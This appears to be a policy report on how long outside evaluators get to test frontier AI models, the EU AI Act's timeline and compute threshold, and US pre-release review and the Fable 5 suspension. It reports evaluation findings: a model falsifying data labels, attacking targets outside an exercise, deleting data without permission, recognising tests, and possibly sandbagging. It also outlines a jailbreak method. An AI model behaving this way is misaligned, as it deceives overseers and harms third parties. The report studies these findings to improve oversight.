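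Delaying only the public release may do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand what AI can do and to react in time. It also argues that by the time a lab wants to sell a model capable of taking over, it will probably be too late to intervene. Both arguments are strongest when the lab keeps using the model during the delay, and much weaker against a rule that also delays internal use for the same period.

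### How long outside testers get

Most outside testing still takes place in a short window before release. The table lists the windows whose lengths are public. Most come from miclchen's list, which an AI model compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports and a person spot-checked. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from its system card. The last column converts each window into weekdays, using exact dates where known and otherwise assuming five weekdays per week.

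| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | about a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | under a week | 5 at most |
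| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Nov 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | CAISI (US government) | one week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | CAISI (US government) | one week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most |

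The last few rows involve different evaluators doing different jobs, so they are not clear evidence of a general decline in testing time. METR's testing windows at OpenAI grew from about a week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. The British institute had less time with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. Labs have also put many models through outside tests without saying how long the testers had, so the published cases may not be typical.

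Testers can have less time to work on a model than their period of access suggests. Apollo had access to Astra for three days but could run large numbers of tests on only two of them. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, worked on it for three weeks, and shared preliminary results six days before release. Developers and testers can also report different durations for the same work. OpenAI's system card for o3 lists METR's testing time as 15 days, while METR reported three weeks.

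The number of tests matters because some bad behaviour is rare. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84).

Testers often work on a version that the public never gets. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, the British institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. Further training can make a model more capable, in which case the results understate the risk, or it can remove a fault that the testers found. A lab can catch some of these changes by rerunning the quick tests on the final version, but outsiders usually have to trust it to do so.

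### What fills a test window

Evaluators first decide which harms to test for and build the tests. They can do much of this before the model arrives, and they can reuse old tests that are still hard for models, though fewer of them are. Anthropic says Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and on its staff's impressions.

Harder tests can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity test, with real software flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp would have had to buy these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Money and staff can speed up this work, but some tests are better built late. OpenAI waited until it had finished training Astra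 to make two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions, so it could be sure that Astra had not trained on them.

Next, the testers have to draw out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or the tester may have written a poor prompt or left out a tool the model needed. Anthropic gives its models search tools and other software, studies their failures and rewrites the prompts. It also tests a version without safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability. For its automated chemical and biological tests, it reports the highest score from any version. Each round of improvements depends on what the testers learned in the one before, so extra compute shortens the rounds but doesn't remove them.

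Extra compute saves the most time when running a finished automated test. The main obstacles for outside testers are caps on their use of the model and the cost of larger tests.

Trials with people are slower. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps by comparing participants who attempt a task with it to others who attempt the task without it. Hiring more participants makes the result more precise, but the trial still takes at least as long as each person needs for the task, which can be several days. Anthropic's biological trials of Mythos Preview took too long to run on the final model, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and used automated scores to argue that the two versions were about equally capable. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests doing them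 periodically instead of for every model.

Someone then has to work out what the results mean. A model may score high because it cheated, or low because the test was faulty. More staff and AI systems that read transcripts help, but people still miss things. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and trust the model's written reasoning too much. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the tests. That error did little harm, but the same mistake in a test for weapons knowledge could have affected the decision to release.

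Finally, the lab needs time to fix the faults testers find. A fix produces a new version, and someone has to check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else. Extra staff can work on several faults at once, but they can't test a fix until it is finished.

As a rough example, a full evaluation might take 20 working days: four to draw out the model's abilities, two for automated runs, eight for a trial with human participants, three for analysis, and three for fixing and retesting. Ten times the compute would cut the automated runs to a few hours, saving less than two days. Doubling the analysts might save one or two more. Running the human trial on an earlier checkpoint, before the testing window opens, would save the most time and cut the window to 12 days, but the slowest and most realistic test would then be of a different version of the model.

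### The 20-business-day standard

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states more cautiously that evaluators often need at least that long when the system is substantially novel.

None of the windows in the table reaches 20 weekdays. GPT-5 comes closest. METR received it on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before its release on 7 August, but spent only about 15 of those days evaluating it. The British institute had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20-weekday standard.

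Anthropic could reply that Opus 4.6 was a point release, not the kind of novel system AEF-1 refers to. That reply is fair under AEF-1 but weaker under the Code, whose wording makes no exception for familiar models. OpenAI could not say the same of Astra, its first model to reach what it calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. However, Apollo was testing Astra for deception, not hacking, and its three days were not necessarily all the testing the model received, since a lab's own staff usually have a model for much longer than any outsider does.

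The Frontier Model Forum's estimates are shorter than the standard's twenty business days. The Forum says a lab can compare a new model with older ones within days, using mostly automated tests, and that this is often enough for a small improvement. A closer look at a model near a dangerous threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The Forum allows extra time if the first results are worrying or if the model needs a full simulation of an attack, and twenty business days is reasonable for those cases. It is probably too long for a minor update, since four weeks is half of OpenAI's median interval between top models in 2026.

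### What testers can't find out in time

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint, and Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than that. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it would first have had to develop further experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time".

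Declining was probably more useful than a hasty all-clear, but it did not affect the release because Anthropic was not obliged to wait for an answer. Of the four parts of a gate, this check had a trigger and some evidence, but no consequence if the evidence was missing.

Apollo reported results for Astra but warned against relying on them. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 51% at the highest setting. Apollo thought that with so much test awareness and so little time, low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

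The British institute had the same problem. It put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. When the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet use, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute couldn't tell whether it would do the same to real targets. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results on release day. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they attacked, so a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a test could still attack real targets.

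With more time, evaluators could build more realistic tests or study what happens inside a model when it identifies a likely test. That would only partly solve the problem of models recognising tests. If they get better at this faster than evaluators get better at disguising tests, a 20-day testing period will produce less evidence each year.

Evaluators' complaints intensified in July 2026. Some told Axios that they now had days with a model instead of weeks. Several groups often share one rate-limited connection, so they reach the limit before they can run a large test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, described "a crisis in benchmarking" and suggested that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it. Canal said one frontier company had dismissed his worry about the price of unpublished flaws and suggested having its model look for new ones on the open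 internet. This was bad advice, given the Hugging Face breach that same month.

Chan traces most of these problems to labs giving access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who insists on four weeks may get none, and one who publishes a harsh report may not get the next model. This plausibly explains the short testing windows and tight limits. It explains test awareness less well, since a legal right of access wouldn't make it harder for a model to tell that it's being tested.

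### The labs' answer: automated and continuous testing

The Frontier Model Forum set out the industry's approach in April 2025, more than a year before these complaints. Labs can run quick automated tests throughout training to look for sudden jumps in capability. If a model improves only as expected, it goes through a short assessment. If it jumps, the lab investigates at once and may tighten security or restrict internal use. The Forum expects automation to make the later stages faster too, and it accepts that some detailed tests may continue during a limited release if the lab has strong enough safeguards in place.

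This is a sensible way to ration effort, and it would catch some problems months earlier than a test at the end. But it depends on the quick tests detecting the changes that matter, and the Forum admits that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from benchmark gains. The Forum also wants investigators to examine unexpectedly low scores, since the model may be underperforming on purpose.

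A lab can now automate much of its safety testing, as OpenAI did when it evaluated Astra. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that models had done for its own staff, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce that step again. Another model imitated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of its predecessor's. No human has to take part in each run, so a lab with enough compute could repeat the test for every checkpoint.

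Even here, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the older model. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better at work than its predecessor, though the check misses cases where a model suspects a test without writing it down.

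Automation helps outside testers less, because they need the lab's permission and compute. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that it had named no partner and set no terms of access. The company also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is standard in computer security for flaws that criminals could exploit. With a new top model every two months, though, a long enough delay would mean the public learns of a fault only after the lab has replaced the model.

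Testing during training would give outsiders far more time than a three-day window. They would also face a stream of unfinished checkpoints and need to know which ones the lab was already using. Whether they can do this depends on the access they get, and the first signs are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot, possibly enough to prevent a clear finding.

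## How long it takes to write and revise AI rules

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission could not enforce such rules until 2 August 2026. OpenAI released fifteen new top models in those five years and three months.

### From proposal to enforcement

| Date | Step | Leading models |
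|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree to include general-purpose models | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose models begin | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 |
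| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes to amend the Act | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments enter into force | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the general-purpose rules | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 |

Writing the EU AI Act took a little over three years. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the date of signature, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives most of the later dates.

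The other two years came from the Act's timetable. Labs had to follow the rules for general-purpose AI from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate labs, order corrections or impose fines for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement, the best model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 130 to about 162.

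Companies had little time with the finished instructions before the transition period ended. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the Commission issued its guidelines on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the obligations began. The Commission adopted its detailed enforcement procedure on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before it could use the procedure, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

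The Commission moved faster once it had its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent labs its first formal requests after 22 days. That is less than half OpenAI's median interval between top models in 2026, although requesting information takes much less work than deciding a case. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

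### Waiting for standards

The Act's strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets into a school, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

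According to the regulation, the delay happened because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The postponement doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

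Standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. It might, for example, require a company to manage risks and leave standards bodies to work out what that involves. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, regulators presume the company meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself what is enough and may later have to defend that decision.

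International standards can take longer to write than the AI Act did. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, puts the time needed for the AI risk management standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC at four to five years, which he calls far too long. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, a lab would release about 26 top models in four years. The delay matters more for a standard that specifies which tests to run than for one on how to organise risk management, because a good management process can stay useful through many model releases.

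For general-purpose models, the EU avoided some of this wait by using a code of practice, which appeared within a year of the Act's entry into force. But the code offers weaker legal protection, because following it doesn't create a presumption that a lab has obeyed the law. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve such codes through further legislation, on the grounds that this was unnecessary for documents with so little legal force.

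The EU can pass a law quickly when its institutions agree on what they want. The Omnibus took only 250 days from proposal to entry into force, according to the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators shortened the usual twenty-day wait after publication to three days because the original high-risk deadline was approaching, and the final text still appeared only nine days before it. Most of the urgent work was to postpone rules, but the Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

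### How a compute threshold ages

The AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4's training exceeded that threshold, while GPT-3's took about a thirtieth of it.

The 10²⁵ threshold was meant to pick out models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one that should change with the technology.

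The threshold has become dated partly because training has become more efficient. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ operations three years later, a 27-fold reduction. OpenAI used about that much compute to train GPT-3. Chips have also become cheaper, by about 1.35-fold a year according to Epoch AI, so the cost of reaching that capability would have fallen about 66-fold over the same three years. Even if algorithms improved only twofold a year, the compute needed would fall to an eighth.

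If Epoch AI's compute estimates are right, the presumption covers one reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, but not another, DeepSeek's R1, although their abilities were comparable.

The threshold weakens further as labs use more compute after pre-training. The Act counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and reinforcement learning before release seems to count too. But a model could still fall below the threshold if better post-training lets a lab cut pre-training by much more than it adds in post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods cut the total cost to about a ninth. If compute fell in proportion, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need about 5.4 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold. The threshold also excludes the compute a model uses to reason about a customer's question after release, which can make it more capable without more training.

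The threshold can also be too low. As training budgets grow, companies far behind the frontier can cross it. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably do so within months. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025).

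No single compute threshold can keep identifying both the most advanced models of the day and every model that could help someone build a weapon. If the aim is to identify the most advanced models, as the preamble suggests, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. If the aim is to identify every model that could help build a weapon, efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since a dangerous ability doesn't become safer when better models appear.

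### Changing the number

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to do so "when necessary" by a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers granted by statute. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Under *Article 97*, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect, and it can do so sooner if both agree early.

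Even with time for drafting, changing the threshold could take well under a year. But the Commission has had the power to do so since August 2024, and it still hadn't changed the threshold from 10²⁵ by July 2026, when the EU's amendments to the Act itself came into force. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on a revision that September. An internal note listed the review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it still hadn't committed to an update. Although the procedure is fast enough, the Commission also has to decide what revision it wants.

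Meanwhile, the Commission can correct individual errors in how the threshold classifies models. A lab whose model is over the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The EU was supposed to set up that panel by August 2025, but in July 2026 the panel had only recently held its first meeting, according to the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

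### Is compute still worth counting?

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that updating the threshold would not fully solve the problem. When labs improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs, regulators could track chips and energy, identify the few companies involved, and roughly predict what the next model could do. If improvements come from other methods, Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier by different routes and regulators to lose track of them. Caputo also thinks the threshold will work as a cutoff in practice, whatever the law calls it, because the AI Office can't test every general-purpose model.

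Some of this has held up well. Reasoning methods have made capability less dependent on pre-training, and open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Caputo's suggestion that pre-training might be reaching its limits looks weaker, because Google began a new generation of models with Gemini 3 Pro and later released Gemini 4. A few companies also still lead. But the compute threshold fails even if pre-training keeps working, because a regulator who counts operations can't see how efficiently a lab used them.

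The best defence of a threshold is that it is an easy first filter to apply. A lab can count operations before anyone has tested the model, and small developers don't have to prove that their models are harmless. A threshold also gives early warning, because a lab has to set aside compute before a large run and can often predict that the model will exceed the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives the lab two weeks from that point to notify the AI Office. If the training run takes three months, the office could know about a model well before there is anything to evaluate.

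Caputo accepts that compute rules kept regulation focused and fairly light, and wants to add checks on data, algorithms and the compute used after training. That seems better than dropping the threshold. Catching too many models creates paperwork for labs and takes up scarce time at the AI Office, which has 36 evaluators. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so officials need some way to find capable models below the threshold.

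### What belongs in the statute

A legislature should decide which companies the law covers, whether officials can demand access to a model, and when they can fine a lab or stop a release. An agency should not be able to give itself those powers. The agency can update thresholds, tests, forms and advice, which go out of date much faster.

EU law similarly limits delegated acts to a statute's "non-essential elements", as Emborg's Verfassungsblog article explains. The compute threshold shows that a statute can set a number and still let the agency revise it.

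| Instrument | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | AI Act | 39 months from proposal to entry into force |
| Amendment to a statute | Digital Omnibus on AI | 250 days |
| Delegated act | A new compute threshold | 3 to 6 months for objections, plus drafting |
| Implementing rules | Procedure for enforcing the model rules | Under 6 months from the 2026 priority list to adoption |
| International standard | ISO/IEC AI risk management | 4 to 5 years |

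The implementing rules may have taken longer than the table suggests, because officials could have started work before they drew up the list. But an agency with a clear instruction can finish a technical rule in months. "When necessary" is a poor instruction because it sets no deadline. The Commission would find it harder to put off the decision if the Act required it to review the threshold every year and publish its reasons for changing or keeping it.

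### The case against haste

The EU might have passed a worse AI law if it had moved faster. If legislators had adopted the 2021 proposal within a year, they would have finished before ChatGPT was released and left out general-purpose models. Because the negotiations were slow, legislators had time to notice this gap.

Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, treats China as a similar warning that rules can become obsolete almost at once. China's internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", including labels for AI-generated content, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But China added separate rules for generative AI in August 2023, less than nine months later, and labelling was hardly a mistake. The EU began applying its own rules on labelling deepfakes in August 2026, almost four years after China issued its rules.

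Haste can also lead to badly drafted rules, but taking longer doesn't always prevent them. Even after three years of negotiation, the definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for companies to tell whether the high-risk rules covered them, and the Omnibus had to rewrite it. Frequent revision also makes it hard for a lab to plan a model, because the rules may change before training finishes. Emborg replies that European governments are investing heavily in AI, but subsidies don't help a company predict which rules it will have to follow.

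Rules made quickly also get less public scrutiny. The Parliament and the Council can block delegated acts or take back the Commission's power to make them, but they don't have to vote for each change. Emborg thinks this keeps enough democratic control. That view is reasonable for changing a compute threshold, but much less so for letting officials ban models.

Rules made without a legislature are also easier to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

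## Government review of individual model releases

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites but doesn't require labs to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The EU relies on a report that labs file at release and on powers the European Commission can use afterwards. China, unlike the US and the EU, makes companies wait for clearance before they offer a model to the public.

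| Gate | Trigger | Evidence | Review time | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | A lab offers a model that may exceed a secret threshold | Classified cyber tests and access to the model | Up to 30 days | None under the order |
| US export controls | Officials see a national security concern | No fixed requirement | None fixed; the Fable 5 ban lasted 18 days | Ban on access by foreigners |
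| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A release or a significant change | The lab's own assessment and report | No wait for approval | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal later |
| China's filing system | A service offered to the public | The company's safety assessment, plus official checks | Often months | No lawful public launch without it |

### Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmark to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model" and which models qualify.

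The other was a voluntary framework under which a lab can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The lab can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

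The window ends when the first partners get the model, although press summaries often describe it as the 30 days before public release, which can be much later. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. A full 30-day review would have started on 8 March, twelve days after staff could begin using the model and three months before the public got a version of it.

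Officials may not use the order's section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no veto and that labs still decide when to release their models. The White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026).

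A review without a veto can still be useful. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, the government can use those 30 days to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers get a similar tool. The order also told officials to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws, and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. None of this requires the lab to delay its release, though a longer window would let defenders fix more.

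The order is much less useful against other dangers because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The NSA director also sets the threshold as well as applying it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, but these centres already have secure facilities, trained staff and defence contracts, so the delay might be small.

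### From 90 days to 30

The government was already testing some models before the order. In early May, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to similar tests in 2024. The order was meant to add classified tests by the security agencies.

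The May draft would have let labs submit models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of executives from the leading AI companies. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

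The origin of the 14-day figure is less clear. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order*, a copy of a Verge article, cites the New York Times for the claim that the earlier draft let companies share models 14 to 90 days before release. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reports, as unconfirmed, that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a 14-day review. It also calls the 90-day review mandatory, which better sources contradict. The 14-day figure may simply come from the lower end of the draft's range.

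Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies, led by Steve Bannon, had asked him to have potentially dangerous models vetted before release. Inside the White House, most officials thought light regulation would help America win the AI race, and even those who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly lobbied Trump before he cancelled the signing. Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a narrower order with the 30-day window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described it as a way to put off a decision on new rules for the most advanced models.

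A 90-day review would have been hard to fit into the labs' release schedules. OpenAI and Anthropic both replace their top models in less time than that, so a full review of one model would usually have started before the lab released the previous one. Fourteen days contain only ten weekdays, half of the 20-business-day standard for evaluations. Thirty days contain about 21, just enough to meet the standard if testers can start on the first day and the lab gives them the full period. The order sets only a maximum, so a lab that provides a model for just three days has still taken part.

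A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) raised a practical objection to the longer window, asking whether a lab that had given the government a model for 90 days could also share it with allied countries for their own tests. Shortening the window to 30 days didn't answer this question, and it came up again in September.

### The Fable 5 suspension

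Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order and before the voluntary framework existed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff to get past the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests.

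At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive itself did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had to comply at once and could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in one evening.

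The government said little about its reasons. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, which cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

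Anthropic said the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak, and that recalling models over such a finding would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

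This is a strong objection if the facts are as Anthropic describes them, since removing one model does little good when others offer the same ability. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. The later decision to lift the controls doesn't show which side was right, because it would make sense both if officials had misunderstood the evidence, as Anthropic believed, and if Anthropic had fixed a real weakness.

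During the suspension, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*. CNN reported that officials considered the model about as capable as Mythos and Fable. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

Investors noticed that the government could now delay a lab's most valuable product. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this "hugely bearish". Other investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access.

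The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and the model returned on 1 July. That is less than the 30 days a full voluntary review can take, but unlike a review before release, the suspension took away a tool that customers had already built into their work. Some of them were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

### What a recall can do that a review cannot

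A recall can address problems that nobody found before release. Testers work with a model for days or weeks, and then hundreds of millions of people try things the testers didn't think of. A recall can also apply to a lab that never volunteered for a review. The government can wait until it has a specific reason to act, so most models are released without delay.

A recall, however, can't undo harm that has already happened or reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters on 9 June, the directive of 12 June would not have reached copies downloaded by then.

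Export controls are also a clumsy way to recall a model. They depend on the user's nationality, so the directive would have let an American criminal keep using a jailbroken Fable 5. It also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been the right people to repair the safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. Such a system could have let a company keep the models available to Americans, but it would not have fixed the jailbreak.

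Anthropic said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could let officials suspend a dangerous feature for everyone, require them to show the lab their evidence, and set a deadline for them to confirm or lift the suspension. Officials could then act as quickly as they did with the June directive, but the company would not have to guess what to fix.

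### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. In The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), an official gives the reason it is still unpublished: the White House doesn't have to share something with everyone just because it is unclassified.

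OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of the last two terms.
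- Labs should submit a version as close to release as possible, and officials from several agencies take part in the review.
- During the review, the lab keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits employees' access and logs who uses it.

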